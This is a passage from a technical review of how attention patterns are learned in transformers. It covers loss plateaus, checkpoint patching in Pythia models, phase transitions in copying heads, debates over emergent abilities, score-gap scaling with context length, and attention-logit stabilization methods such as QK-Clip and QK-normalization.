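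The plateau also appeared in experiments with linear attention, which has no softmax, so it could not have been caused by saturation or by the small softmax derivatives that occur when attention is spread evenly. Putting the softmax back made the plateau longer. Softmax gradients, which Hoffmann and colleagues blamed for the plateau in their vision transformers, can therefore lengthen a plateau but aren't necessary for one.

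During the plateau, the model already copied the first number correctly but tended to repeat the same number for the rest. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs matched the output that followed, and the vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The vectors became parallel only after passing through the attention layer. Meanwhile, the share of attention on the relevant positions rose gradually, with a noticeable increase between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved, and ended near 0.8.

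Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention on the relevant positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 made the model learn faster and reduced the peak similarity to about 0.6, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau. They also froze components from a finished run and retrained the rest of the model from random weights. There was no significant plateau when they froze the query and key weights and the embeddings. A plateau remained when they froze only the perceptrons, or only the embeddings and output layer.

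The tests on larger models covered only the repetitive outputs and parallel vectors. In four Pythia models, the average similarity in the last layer rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another open language model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These measurements show that language models go through a similar early state, but not that slow attention learning causes it.

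### Pasting later attention into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, directly tested attention patterns in Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. The tasks were copying an earlier string, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and finishing a sentence with the name of the person receiving something rather than the giver. The researchers tested each task with a single prompt and counted the ability as acquired once the model ranked the correct next token as most likely.

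Models that differed only in their random seed often acquired the ability at very different points in training. Some small models never learned to copy the string, while all the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) had already found that small models trained on addition fall into two clusters, with some seeds generalizing well to longer numbers and others poorly. Baherwani and colleagues add that the timing is also random.

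They then compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one before it. They patched one head at a time, replacing its attention weights in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one. Everything else, including the values that the head moved, still came from the earlier model. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then patched the top 16 together. This produced most of the increase in that probability between the two checkpoints. Patching fewer heads had a smaller effect, so the ability depended on several heads. For copying a string, these included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied.

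This is causal evidence about a real language model, but it covers a short stretch of training. Neighbouring checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the earlier model's perceptrons and OV circuits had already received nearly all the training that the later model's had. The experiment shows that the attention patterns were the last missing part, but it can't show how long the other parts took to learn. A jump that looks abrupt from one checkpoint to the next may also have taken hundreds of steps.

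The choice of heads is another limitation. The researchers selected heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result. They excluded heads whose attention to the first token grew for every query, because many such heads ranked highly without an interpretable pattern. When they repeated the selection with other copying prompts in the largest models, the sets of heads overlapped only partly, though about five times as much as random sets would. On average, the heads common to two sets made up 23% of the heads in either set.

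The overall loss of a language model falls smoothly even when abilities appear this suddenly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) explains this by following the loss on individual tokens. In a synthetic task with one correct answer per example, the loss on most tokens stayed high and nearly constant, then dropped within a short interval. These drops came at different times, so the average over many tokens could fall smoothly.

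### Context length, sparsity and the number of heads

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used two synthetic tasks to study what makes a pattern hard to learn. In the first, the model reads a row of random bits and outputs another row of the same length. Each output bit is the parity of a fixed set of input bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 16 input bits and three relevant bits per output, a one-layer transformer's loss went through a series of plateaus and drops. During one drop that the researchers examined, two heads went from spreading their attention nearly evenly to focusing it on the three bits that determine a single output bit.

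With 8 input bits, the model learned to compute parity over sets of any size. With 16, it struggled most when about half the bits were relevant. With 32, it almost always failed within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. The number of possible sets explains much of this pattern. Sixteen positions give 16 sets of one, 560 sets of three and 12,870 sets of eight, but only one set of all sixteen. Parity also gives the model little guidance, because if even one relevant bit is missing, the others reveal nothing about the answer.

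These results are compatible with those of Zucchet and colleagues, for whom more relevant positions always meant faster learning. Their extra positions held copies of the same vector, so attending to any one of them helped, whereas each additional bit in a parity is another piece of information that the model must find.

The second task was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that is repeatedly updated. Each cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 lookup tables. The model has to infer the table from earlier rows. Longer rows made the plateau longer, even though the relevant positions are always three neighbouring cells of the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores of the three relevant cells in every head, the plateau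 shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. The same intervention let a model learn parities of eight bits out of 16 in under 1,000 steps, while an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000.

The automaton experiments used a fixed number of tokens per batch, so longer rows also meant fewer sequences per batch and noisier gradients. This alone is unlikely to have caused the longer plateaus, given the effect of the intervention.

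More heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. The researchers also divided a fixed model width of 128 among different numbers of heads. Even 128 heads of dimension 1 could learn the parities of three bits. On the cellular automaton, heads this small learned much more slowly than fewer, larger ones, probably because a head needs some capacity to carry information about the lookup table. Many fairly small heads worked best on both tasks.

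Baherwani and colleagues suspect that more heads help because each one searches for the pattern independently. That would fit Snell and colleagues' finding that one well-initialized head out of eight was usually enough. But heads don't always search independently. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained a three-head layer to predict tokens that depended on three groups of earlier positions, each less important than the one before. By step 60, all three heads were attending mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own. When the researchers initialized all the heads' attention and value weights to exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the model learned to use only the most important group.

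Zucchet and colleagues even found that more heads slightly lengthened the plateau. In their fit, it was about 1.4 times longer with eight heads than with one, though they did not adjust the learning rate for each size. Their task has only one pattern to find, while the parity task has 16, one per output bit. Extra heads probably help more when they can divide several patterns between them.

### How far attention is the bottleneck

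Directing a model's attention to the relevant positions shortened the plateau in the moving-sum, parity and cellular-automaton tasks. This supports Baherwani and colleagues' claim that learning the attention pattern is the bottleneck, but the intervention also gives the model part of the solution. A fair test would compare this with supplying the other part instead, which is possible in the toy model. For d = 64 and T = 512, the plateau lasts about 5,600 units of training time when the model has to learn both parts. If attention is fully on the relevant position from the start, learning W takes only about 50 units to reduce the loss to a fifth of its starting value. If W is correct from the start and attention is even, learning the scores takes about 530 units.

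Attention is the slower part to learn in this example, but supplying either part already trained removes at least nine-tenths of the plateau. Most of the delay occurs because each part learns slowly until the other has been learned. Gopalani and Hu's experiments don't rule this out for their transformer, because they never supplied trained value and output weights without trained query and key weights. The trained perceptrons that didn't help are a separate component from these weights. Supplying trained value and output weights alone might also have shortened the plateau considerably.

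Plateaus also occur in networks that have no attention. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) reports the same alternation of plateaus and rapid drops in loss in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and linear attention. During each plateau, the weights are near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. The network first behaves as if it had a single neuron, convolutional filter or attention head, then as if it had two, and so on. The number and length of the plateaus depend on the data and the starting weights, and larger starting weights can make the whole loss curve smooth.

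Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts in deep fully connected networks when some layers start with very small weights. With two such layers, the plateau's length grows with the logarithm of one over the starting size of the weights, so reducing that size from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 1.5 times longer. The same reduction makes it ten times longer with three small layers and a hundred times longer with four.

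The shared cause is that the network's output depends on a product of quantities that all start small, so each one gets a weak gradient until the others have grown. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, the product is αw. Attention adds the factor 1/T, which makes α start smaller in longer contexts.

Models without attention can also have difficulty finding the relevant positions. Baherwani and colleagues also trained an MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through learned weights that don't depend on the content. It learned the parity task about ten times faster than the transformer, but did worse on the cellular automaton, where it has to learn the same three-cell pattern separately for every position. Several recurrent architectures, including Mamba, did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

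Baherwani and colleagues note that they tested only elementary abilities, in language models with fewer than a billion parameters. Their synthetic tasks also keep the relevant positions the same in every sequence. An induction head has to find its position from the content, so its attention may develop differently.

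## Whether a copying head appears through a true phase transition

A sharp rise in attention at the end of a plateau is not necessarily a phase transition. In a phase transition, the state a system settles into changes non-smoothly as some condition varies. In the theory of Lavie and colleagues, the system is a head that learns to copy the previous token, and the condition is the number of training sequences.

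### Jumps, kinks and steep curves

Physicists tell phases apart by an order parameter, a number such as the density of water or the magnetization of iron. In a first-order transition, this number jumps. Water at its boiling point turns into steam about 1,600 times less dense, and no density in between is stable. In a second-order transition, the number changes continuously, but its curve has a kink. As iron cools, its magnetization stays at zero until 770 °C and then starts to grow. In a crossover, the change may be fast, but the curve is smooth everywhere, as when butter softens in a warm room.

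A steep curve on a graph could be a jump, a kink or a crossover. Only an infinitely large system has a true jump or kink, because random fluctuations round off both in a finite one. As the system grows, a phase transition continues to sharpen, while a crossover keeps a finite width.

### A landscape of attention patterns

Lavie and colleagues study the task of the first head in an induction circuit. The input is a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V. The target at each position is the previous token, except at the first position, where it is the last token in the sequence. There is no causal mask, so the head can attend to every position and L equals the context length T.

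One approach is to calculate which attention pattern is most probable after training on P sequences, without following gradient descent step by step. Random weights make some patterns more likely than others before training, and these probabilities form the prior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by combining the prior with how well a head using each pattern can fit the targets, averaged over all the weights that could produce the pattern. The negative logarithm of the posterior acts as a landscape whose lowest point is the most probable pattern.

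An attention matrix for 25 positions has 625 entries. All positions play the same role in this task, so Lavie and colleagues reduce the matrix to a mixture of two patterns:

attention = c_even × (equal attention to all positions) + c_copy × (attention to the previous position)

The two coefficients are the order parameters. These two patterns account for almost the whole attention matrix in trained softmax heads, and for more than 80% of it in linear heads once attention is no longer zero.

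The prior favours patterns that random weights produce easily. With L = 25 and V = 5, the settings of the main experiments, it penalises copying about 35 times as much as even attention of the same strength, because copying needs a separate match between each position and its neighbour, while even attention needs only a single direction shared by all positions. The data favour patterns that predict the targets, and the influence of the data grows with P.

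### Linear attention pools before it copies

In linear attention, each attention weight is a score divided by L, so the weights can be zero or negative and need not add up to one. With very few training sequences, the most probable head has no attention, and both coefficients are zero.

At about 23 sequences, the low point at zero flattens and then becomes unstable. The coefficient c_even grows continuously from zero, which makes this a second-order transition. The head now pools the whole context, so its output reflects which tokens are common in the sequence, but not their order.

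With more data, copying becomes worthwhile too. It grows gradually, in a crossover that the theory predicts at around 322 sequences, because the two coefficients are coupled. An even average already contains the previous token, so once c_even is nonzero, it pushes c_copy away from zero as well. If the coefficients were independent, copying would appear through a second transition.

The paper also gives a figure of about 100 sequences for the first transition. The calculation puts the start of pooling at 23 sequences, which is close to where attention in trained heads first departs from zero, near 20. By 100 sequences, the heads already attend to all positions equally, so 100 fits the established pooling stage better than its onset.

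### Softmax attention jumps

Softmax weights always add up to one, so only one number is free, the attention weight a on the previous token. Even attention costs nothing, because it only requires equal scores. In terms of a and the score gap Δ, the landscape of Lavie and colleagues is approximately

height = Δ² − (P/σ²)(1 − 1/V) · a² / (Σ_b a_b² + Vσ²/(LP))

Here a_b is the weight on position b, and σ² is the theory's assumed noise in the targets, which is 30 in the experiments. The first term is the prior's penalty on the score gap, and the second is the improvement in fit. For a very small gap, the improvement exceeds the penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the gap. For a medium gap, the penalty is larger. For a large gap, the improvement can exceed the penalty again, because the attention weight grows almost exponentially with the gap while the weight is small.

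The table gives the height for L = 25 and V = 5, using the exact coefficient of 0.96 for the first term. Lower values are more probable.

| Score gap | Weight on the previous token | 200 sequences | 276 sequences | 400 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| 0.37 | 0.06 | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.20 | −0.91 |
| 1.7 | 0.19 | 0.78 | −0.25 | −1.99 |
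| 2.5 | 0.34 | 2.27 | 0.57 | −2.24 |

With 200 sequences, the lowest point is close to even attention. With 276, there are two equally low points with a ridge between them. With slightly more data, the most probable weight on the previous token jumps from about 6% to 19%, which is a first-order transition. The jump is sharp because the posterior multiplies these heights by 375 in its exponent, so if two patterns differ in height by 0.02, the lower one is about 1,800 times as probable.

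The jump alone does not make attention sharp. Even at 800 sequences, the formula gives the previous token an attention weight of only about 36%. The head can still copy reasonably well because its output weights can amplify the information it reads.

### The cost of longer sequences

For softmax attention, the critical number of training sequences grows as L ln² L. The ln² L factor arises because a head needs a score gap of roughly ln L to make one position stand out among L, and the number of sequences required scales with the square of that gap. For linear attention, the number of sequences at which copying takes over grows as L^(3/2) V^(1/2). The earlier pooling transition grows as V² and barely depends on L when sequences are long.

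Under these laws, lengthening sequences from 25 to 250 tokens requires about 29 times as many training sequences with softmax attention and 32 times as many with linear attention. Lengthening them from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens requires 18 times as many with softmax and 32 times as many with linear attention. Softmax's advantage therefore appears mainly in long sequences. At the length used in the experiments, both kinds of head learn to copy with around 300 training sequences.

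The softmax law leaves out the vocabulary size V because it assumes that V is small compared with ln² L, which is only about 48 for a sequence of 1,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the fuller formula grows roughly as L ln L √V, so the predicted value also increases with vocabulary size under softmax. Both laws assume that the noise σ² grows in proportion to L. With fixed noise, each would lose a factor of L, but the approximations behind them would eventually fail.

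How much softmax attention differs from linear attention depends on the task. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, studied a task that resembles copying a single token, in which the output depends on one token at a random position. With unlimited data, softmax attention reached the lowest possible error and linear attention could not. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports that on regression from random examples in the prompt, softmax attention behaves more like linear attention as prompts get longer.

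### Checks on trained heads

Lavie and colleagues trained heads on training sets of 14 sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences, with ten models per size. They first used Adam, then continued with Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to each gradient step so that the weights eventually become samples from the posterior. With softmax, the loss dropped abruptly near 300 sequences, and c_copy jumped at the same point. With linear attention, both coefficients closely followed the predicted curves. The predicted boundaries also matched the experiments when the researchers varied L and V.

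The agreement with Adam is useful because the theory describes the posterior, and an ordinary optimizer could have converged to a different solution. With linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck at a higher loss. The researchers excluded these runs based on their loss, not on their agreement with the theory. The softmax runs didn't need this filtering. The Langevin runs are a weaker check than they appear, because each started from a solution that Adam had already found.

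The tests also can't fully establish that the softmax transition is first-order. In the formula above, the two low points both exist only between about 267 and 297 sequences, and 275 was the only size tested in that range. There would be more direct evidence if heads trained on the same data settled into different patterns depending on where they started, or if the jump became sharper as L grew.

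### Amount of data and training time

In this theory, the horizontal axis is the size of the training set, and each point is a separate model trained until it converges. The earlier *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) also finds a transition as the amount of data grows, from attention based on position to attention based on content. The sudden changes seen in language models, however, happen within a single training run.

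Language models usually see new text at every step, so data and training time increase together, but a transition in one need not appear in the other. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) study a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. As the number of samples rises from 600 to 700, the most probable arrangement of the features under the posterior changes from a pentagon to a hexagon. They never saw gradient descent make this change during training, perhaps because a high barrier separates the two arrangements. They conjecture that a sudden change during training usually does have a counterpart in the posterior.

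The copying task also trains the head more directly than language modelling does. The head's target at every position is the previous token, whereas a previous-token head in a language model mostly helps through later heads that use what it writes, so the benefit of copying depends on whether those heads have formed. Lavie and colleagues' theory covers one head in one layer, with random tokens and no causal mask. They name a two-layer model with a mask as the next step and note that it could change the kind of transition.

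### Could the jump come from the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to produce five digits and gets each one right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

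"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but a measure based on the number of wrong tokens improved smoothly on the same outputs. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent.

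The argument has critics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the score used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench can miss them. For example, four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score 8.5, far below the threshold of 100. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues in which performance began to improve at a certain training loss, even when measured with continuous metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

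Order parameters provide another way to reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, because they measure the attention pattern itself and involve no pass mark. In the softmax theory, the attention weight jumps, and the score gap behind it also jumps, from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the softmax can't be creating the jump by turning a smooth change in scores into a steep change in weights. The loss per token also drops abruptly, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation assumes that it changes smoothly. However, their argument concerns models of different sizes, while Lavie and colleagues vary only the amount of data, so a jump in one copying head does not show that the jumps in BIG-Bench were real.

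Graded measures also change abruptly in language models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) tracked four measures in a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The attention of the best induction head, its contribution to the correct logit and the average rank of the correct token all changed at about the same time. Accuracy, the only all-or-nothing measure, changed slightly later. The choice of metric therefore can't be the only cause of the abrupt change, but a fast crossover would produce the same curves.

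### Whether anyone could see it coming

Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition happens without warning, which makes the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable" from observable quantities. Linear attention would show warning signs, because near its second-order transition the landscape flattens and random differences between trained models grow. The later drift towards copying is also visible as it happens.

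The theory's formula suggests that softmax attention to the previous token rises slightly before the jump. With L = 25, uniform attention would give that token a weight of 0.040. The most probable weight is 0.042 at 100 sequences, 0.047 at 200 and 0.057 just before the jump. Averaging over many sequences could reveal such a small rise, but someone who did not already know the theory could not tell from a weight of 0.057 that a jump was near.

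The claim also does not directly apply to a developer who monitors one model during training. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, the score gap grows throughout the plateau, so a developer who knew which position to watch could anticipate the change. That model has its own simplifications, but it describes change over training time, which is what a developer observes.

An event can also be predictable without a warning sign. The theory gives the critical number of sequences in advance from L, V and the noise. For induction heads in language models, Aoyama and colleagues found that two settings predict the number of training tokens at which the heads form:

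tokens ≈ e^13.26 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context length)^0.38

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and model size had no significant effect. The timing also varied little between random seeds in the six settings that were run with three seeds each.

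Specific abilities seem harder to predict, because their timing varied so much between seeds in the Pythia models of Baherwani and colleagues. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows how such variation can mislead a forecast based on one run per model size. If some seeds succeed and others fail, the curve can look smooth or contain a jump depending on which seeds the researchers used. More seeds would reveal the two groups. The formula for induction heads comes from runs in which the heads had already formed, and a developer watching for an ability that no earlier model had shown would have no such runs to fit.

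## How sharp attention becomes and what limits it

A head that has found the relevant position may still give it only a modest share of its attention, as the softmax heads in Lavie and colleagues' theory do. The share depends on how much higher that position scores than the others and on how many others there are.

### The score gap a head needs

As in the model of Zucchet and colleagues, suppose the relevant position scores Δ above the other T − 1 positions, which all tie. Setting its attention weight, e^Δ / (e^Δ + T − 1), equal to 1 − ε and solving for Δ gives the gap a head needs for any chosen share:

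Δ = ln((T − 1)(1 − ε) / ε)

| Positions | Gap for 50% | Gap for 90% | Gap for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 128,000 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

A thousandfold increase in context length adds 6.9 to the gap, whatever share of attention the relevant position gets. If the other scores differ, the formula gives the minimum distance between the highest and lowest scores. A single other position with a close score can also keep attention from becoming sharp. If it scores only 3 below the relevant position, the relevant position can get at most about 95% of the attention, however low the remaining scores are.

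### Why training keeps widening the gap

The softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly 1, so a head can usually lower its loss a little more by widening the gap between that position's score and the others. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) worked out where this leads for a model with one trainable query vector p and a fixed key for each token. A fixed output vector turns the attention-weighted average into a number whose sign should match the sequence's label. The most useful token is the one whose value moves this number furthest towards the correct label.

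Under the conditions below, p keeps growing in length and its direction approaches the solution of this problem:

find the shortest p such that p · (k_best − k_t) ≥ 1 for every other token t

This is a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between two groups. Here, the margin is the smallest score gap between the most useful token and any other. Attention to each other token shrinks exponentially as its gap grows, so when p is long, nearly all the misplaced attention goes to the token with the smallest gap. The best direction for a given length is therefore the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible.

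In an example from the paper, the useful token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the other two have the keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The shortest p that meets the condition is about (−0.10, 0.99), which gives gaps of 1 and 1.1. Multiplying p by five raises the gaps to 5 and 5.5, and the attention on the useful token to 98.9%.

The proof that p grows without limit from any starting point assumes that the output vector stays fixed, the learning rate is small and all tokens in a sequence except the best one are equally useful. Even then, gradient descent is guaranteed to find the max-margin direction only if there is a single training sequence. When the other tokens differ in usefulness, p can end up selecting a token that is better than its closest competitors but not the best in the sequence. Tarzanagh and colleagues also studied training the output vector together with p, but there they analysed the best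 solution at each permitted length instead of following gradient descent.

Under plain gradient descent, the gap in attention scores grows slowly because the gradient shrinks as attention becomes sharp. With fixed value vectors, raising the attention on a token from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the gap but takes about ten times as long as reaching 99%. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, eventually balances the weakening gradient.

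### Why the usual divisor ignores context length

Dividing by √d_k offsets the number of terms in each dot product, but it does not offset the number of positions in the softmax. With a score gap of 11.5, a head gives the relevant position 99% of its attention among 1,000 positions, 50% among 100,000, and 9% among a million.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all scores stay between two fixed limits, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/T as the context length T grows. It extends this to every head that attends to the whole context in a model with a finite vocabulary. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) derives such limits from the lengths of the query and key vectors. If no query is longer than R_q and no key is longer than R_k, no score can exceed R_q R_k / √d_k in absolute value. Rotary position embedding, a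 common method that encodes position by rotating queries and keys, does not change this limit because rotation preserves length.

Despite these results, a trained head can still focus in a context of ordinary length, because training can produce whatever gap the training lengths require, within the range the architecture allows. Focusing becomes harder when people use the model on much longer texts, where the weights are the same but far more positions compete for attention.

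### How scores should grow with length

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor β that increases with context length T. If β is too small, many positions share the attention, and if it is too large, the top-scoring position gets nearly all of it. Researchers have derived critical values of β, separating these two regimes, that grow as √(ln T), ln T or (ln T)². *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that these growth rates differ because they depend on how the competing scores are distributed.

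They count the positions whose scores lie within a distance t of the highest score and call this number N(t). After multiplication by β, each of these positions has at least e^(−βt) times the top position's attention. Together they have at least N(t)e^(−βt) times as much, which is small only if βt is well above ln N(t). Since this must hold at every distance, the critical multiplier is the largest value of

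ln N(t) / t

If all the competitors are the same distance Δ below the top score, the critical multiplier is ln T / Δ, which agrees with the score-gap formula. If the scores are independent Gaussian numbers, the highest is about √(2 ln T) standard deviations above the average. The multiplier, ln T divided by this gap, therefore grows as √(ln T), which matches the threshold that Giorlandino and Goldt found for untrained transformers. If the gap instead shrinks as 1/ln T, the multiplier must grow as (ln T)².

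Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, found that β must grow as a power of T instead. In their model, the keys are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and a key's score is the cosine of its angle to the query. No score can exceed 1, so as the context grows, more keys score just below 1. Once the scores are multiplied by β, only keys within about 1/√β of the query still compete for attention. The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, so the number of such keys is proportional to T β^(−(d−1)/2). To keep this number constant, β must grow as T^(2/(d−1)).

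| Competing scores | Critical multiplier grows as | Increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | √(ln T) | 1.4 times |
| All at a fixed gap | ln T | 2 times |
| At a gap shrinking as 1/ln T | (ln T)² | 4 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 5 | T^(1/2) | 32 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 64 | T^(2/63) | 1.2 times |

Any power of T eventually outgrows any power of ln T, but with 64 dimensions the power of T grows more slowly than all the others over this range. The relevant dimension may be lower than d_k, though, because Bruno and colleagues show that d counts only the directions in which the keys vary. They also ask when attention can separate the closest key from others that are almost as close, which is harder than what most copying heads have to do. A head that has to pick out one distinct match among unrelated tokens is nearer to the fixed-gap case,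 and if several near matches lead to the same next token, the head doesn't need to separate them.

Hayase and Karakida tested the exponent of ln T in real models. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its 8,192-token training length, its predictions were best with an exponent between 2 and 2.5. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model with a separate adjustable multiplier for each context length up to 1,024, and the learned multipliers fitted an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5. Both results are evidence against a universal ln T rule, which Qwen's developers had used by default. The second estimate is less precise than it looks, because the fit covered lengths from 64 to 1,024, over which ln T rises only from 4.2 to 6.9.

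### Runaway scores

Large training runs can produce scores far larger than any gap in the first table. A score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them, divided by √d_k. In *QUEST*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) distinguish the effects of the two lengths: a longer query scales up all the scores in its row, which sharpens its attention, while a longer key draws more attention to its token from every query that points in a similar direction.

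The two lengths can also drive each other up, because longer keys produce larger query updates and longer queries produce larger key updates. Govindarajan and colleagues showed the danger with a task in which the model had to find an unusual vector in a sequence and report its label. In about half the training sequences, a fixed pattern revealed which vector was unusual. In failed runs with standard attention, keys carrying this pattern grew longer throughout training, and the model never learned the general rule.

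Attention entropy, −Σ_j a_j ln a_j, measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Over 1,000 positions, it is about 6.9 when attention is even and about 0.125 when one position gets 99% and the others share the rest equally. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) reports that unstable training often coincided with entropy falling to near zero, which it calls entropy collapse. It also proves that the lowest entropy a head can reach falls almost exponentially as the largest singular value of its combined query-key matrix grows. This value is the most the matrix can stretch a vector.

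To test for a causal effect, Zhai and colleagues suddenly multiplied all the attention scores of a vision transformer by ten. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, this made attention entropy drop to near zero and training become unstable. At epoch 50, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. The experiment shows that a sudden increase in scores can destabilize training, but not that sharp attention is harmful in itself. Previous-token heads in healthy models can put 99% of their attention on one position. The harm seems to depend on timing, as it does in the models of Zhu and colleagues, where upper layers became sharp too early.

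Long queries and keys also make training fragile by amplifying the effect of weight updates. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, point out that a change in a key alters the score in proportion to the query's length, so the same step in the weights changes attention more as the vectors grow. Their one-billion-parameter model became unstable at a very high learning rate, but lowering the rate for the query and key weights alone fully stabilized it.

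The original fault can even lie outside attention. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, rounded some of the gradients of a small GPT-2 model to four bits. Rounding the query and key gradients drove attention scores to 1.73 million. Rounding the gradients of the perceptrons or the value weights also made the query weights grow out of control, and all four runs collapsed. The researchers then removed the part of each update along the three strongest directions of the query and key weights. This kept the largest singular value of the query weights between 11 and 15 and prevented collapse. Removing an equally large part in other directions let that value reach 237 to 491, so the growth depended on those three directions.

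### Clipping and normalization

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on its trillion-parameter language model, describes a way to clip the weights when attention scores become too large. The company used Muon, an optimizer whose updates have about the same strength in every direction. In a 53-billion-parameter test model, the largest scores soon exceeded 1,000. The developers suspect that Muon's updates more often reinforce directions already strong in the weights, and that multiplying queries by keys compounds the growth.

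Kimi K2's developers used a method called QK-Clip, which checks the largest score S of each head after every training step. If S exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(τ/S) each. For example, with τ = 100 and S = 400, both sets of weights are halved and the largest score returns to 100. Kimi K2's attention has a key component shared by all heads, so the developers adjusted the rule slightly for that part. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of heads exceeded the threshold at least once. After that, none did, and the model completed its training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. A threshold of 100 hardly limits how sharp attention can be, since a head can put 99% of its attention on one position among a million if that position's score is 18.4 higher than each of the others.

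Query-key normalization rescales every query and key at every step, usually by dividing each vector by the root mean square of its components and then multiplying each component by a learned gain. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become common in large language models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has a context of a million tokens, also uses a normalization step to avoid exploding attention scores. Its heads attend partly to compressed blocks of earlier text, which reduces the number of competing positions.

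Direct comparisons favour normalization over clipping. Anson and Aitchison trained one-billion-parameter models at three learning rates, and clipping failed to prevent instability at the highest rate. In *QK-Normed MLA*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two 400-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, and the normalized model averaged 46.3% on eight tests, against 44.8% for the clipped one. At a deliberately excessive learning rate, the clipped model failed at step 884 while the normalized one kept learning. Moonshot AI had rejected normalization because its type of attention stores compressed keys, but Han and colleagues found an exact way to normalize them that slowed text generation by less than 2%. Both comparisons used models far smaller than Kimi K2.

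Normalization also discards information held in the lengths of keys. Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between sequences in models with 190 million parameters, leaving the keys' directions unchanged. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention, so that model used key length to make predictions. It rose by only 0.00012 with normalization, which makes key lengths nearly equal. Even so, the normalized model had the lower validation loss at that size, 4.10 against 4.19, and at 7 billion parameters the two models were almost equal, at 2.90 with normalization and 2.89 without. The normalized model apparently encodes most of the useful information in other ways.

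### The limit that normalization sets

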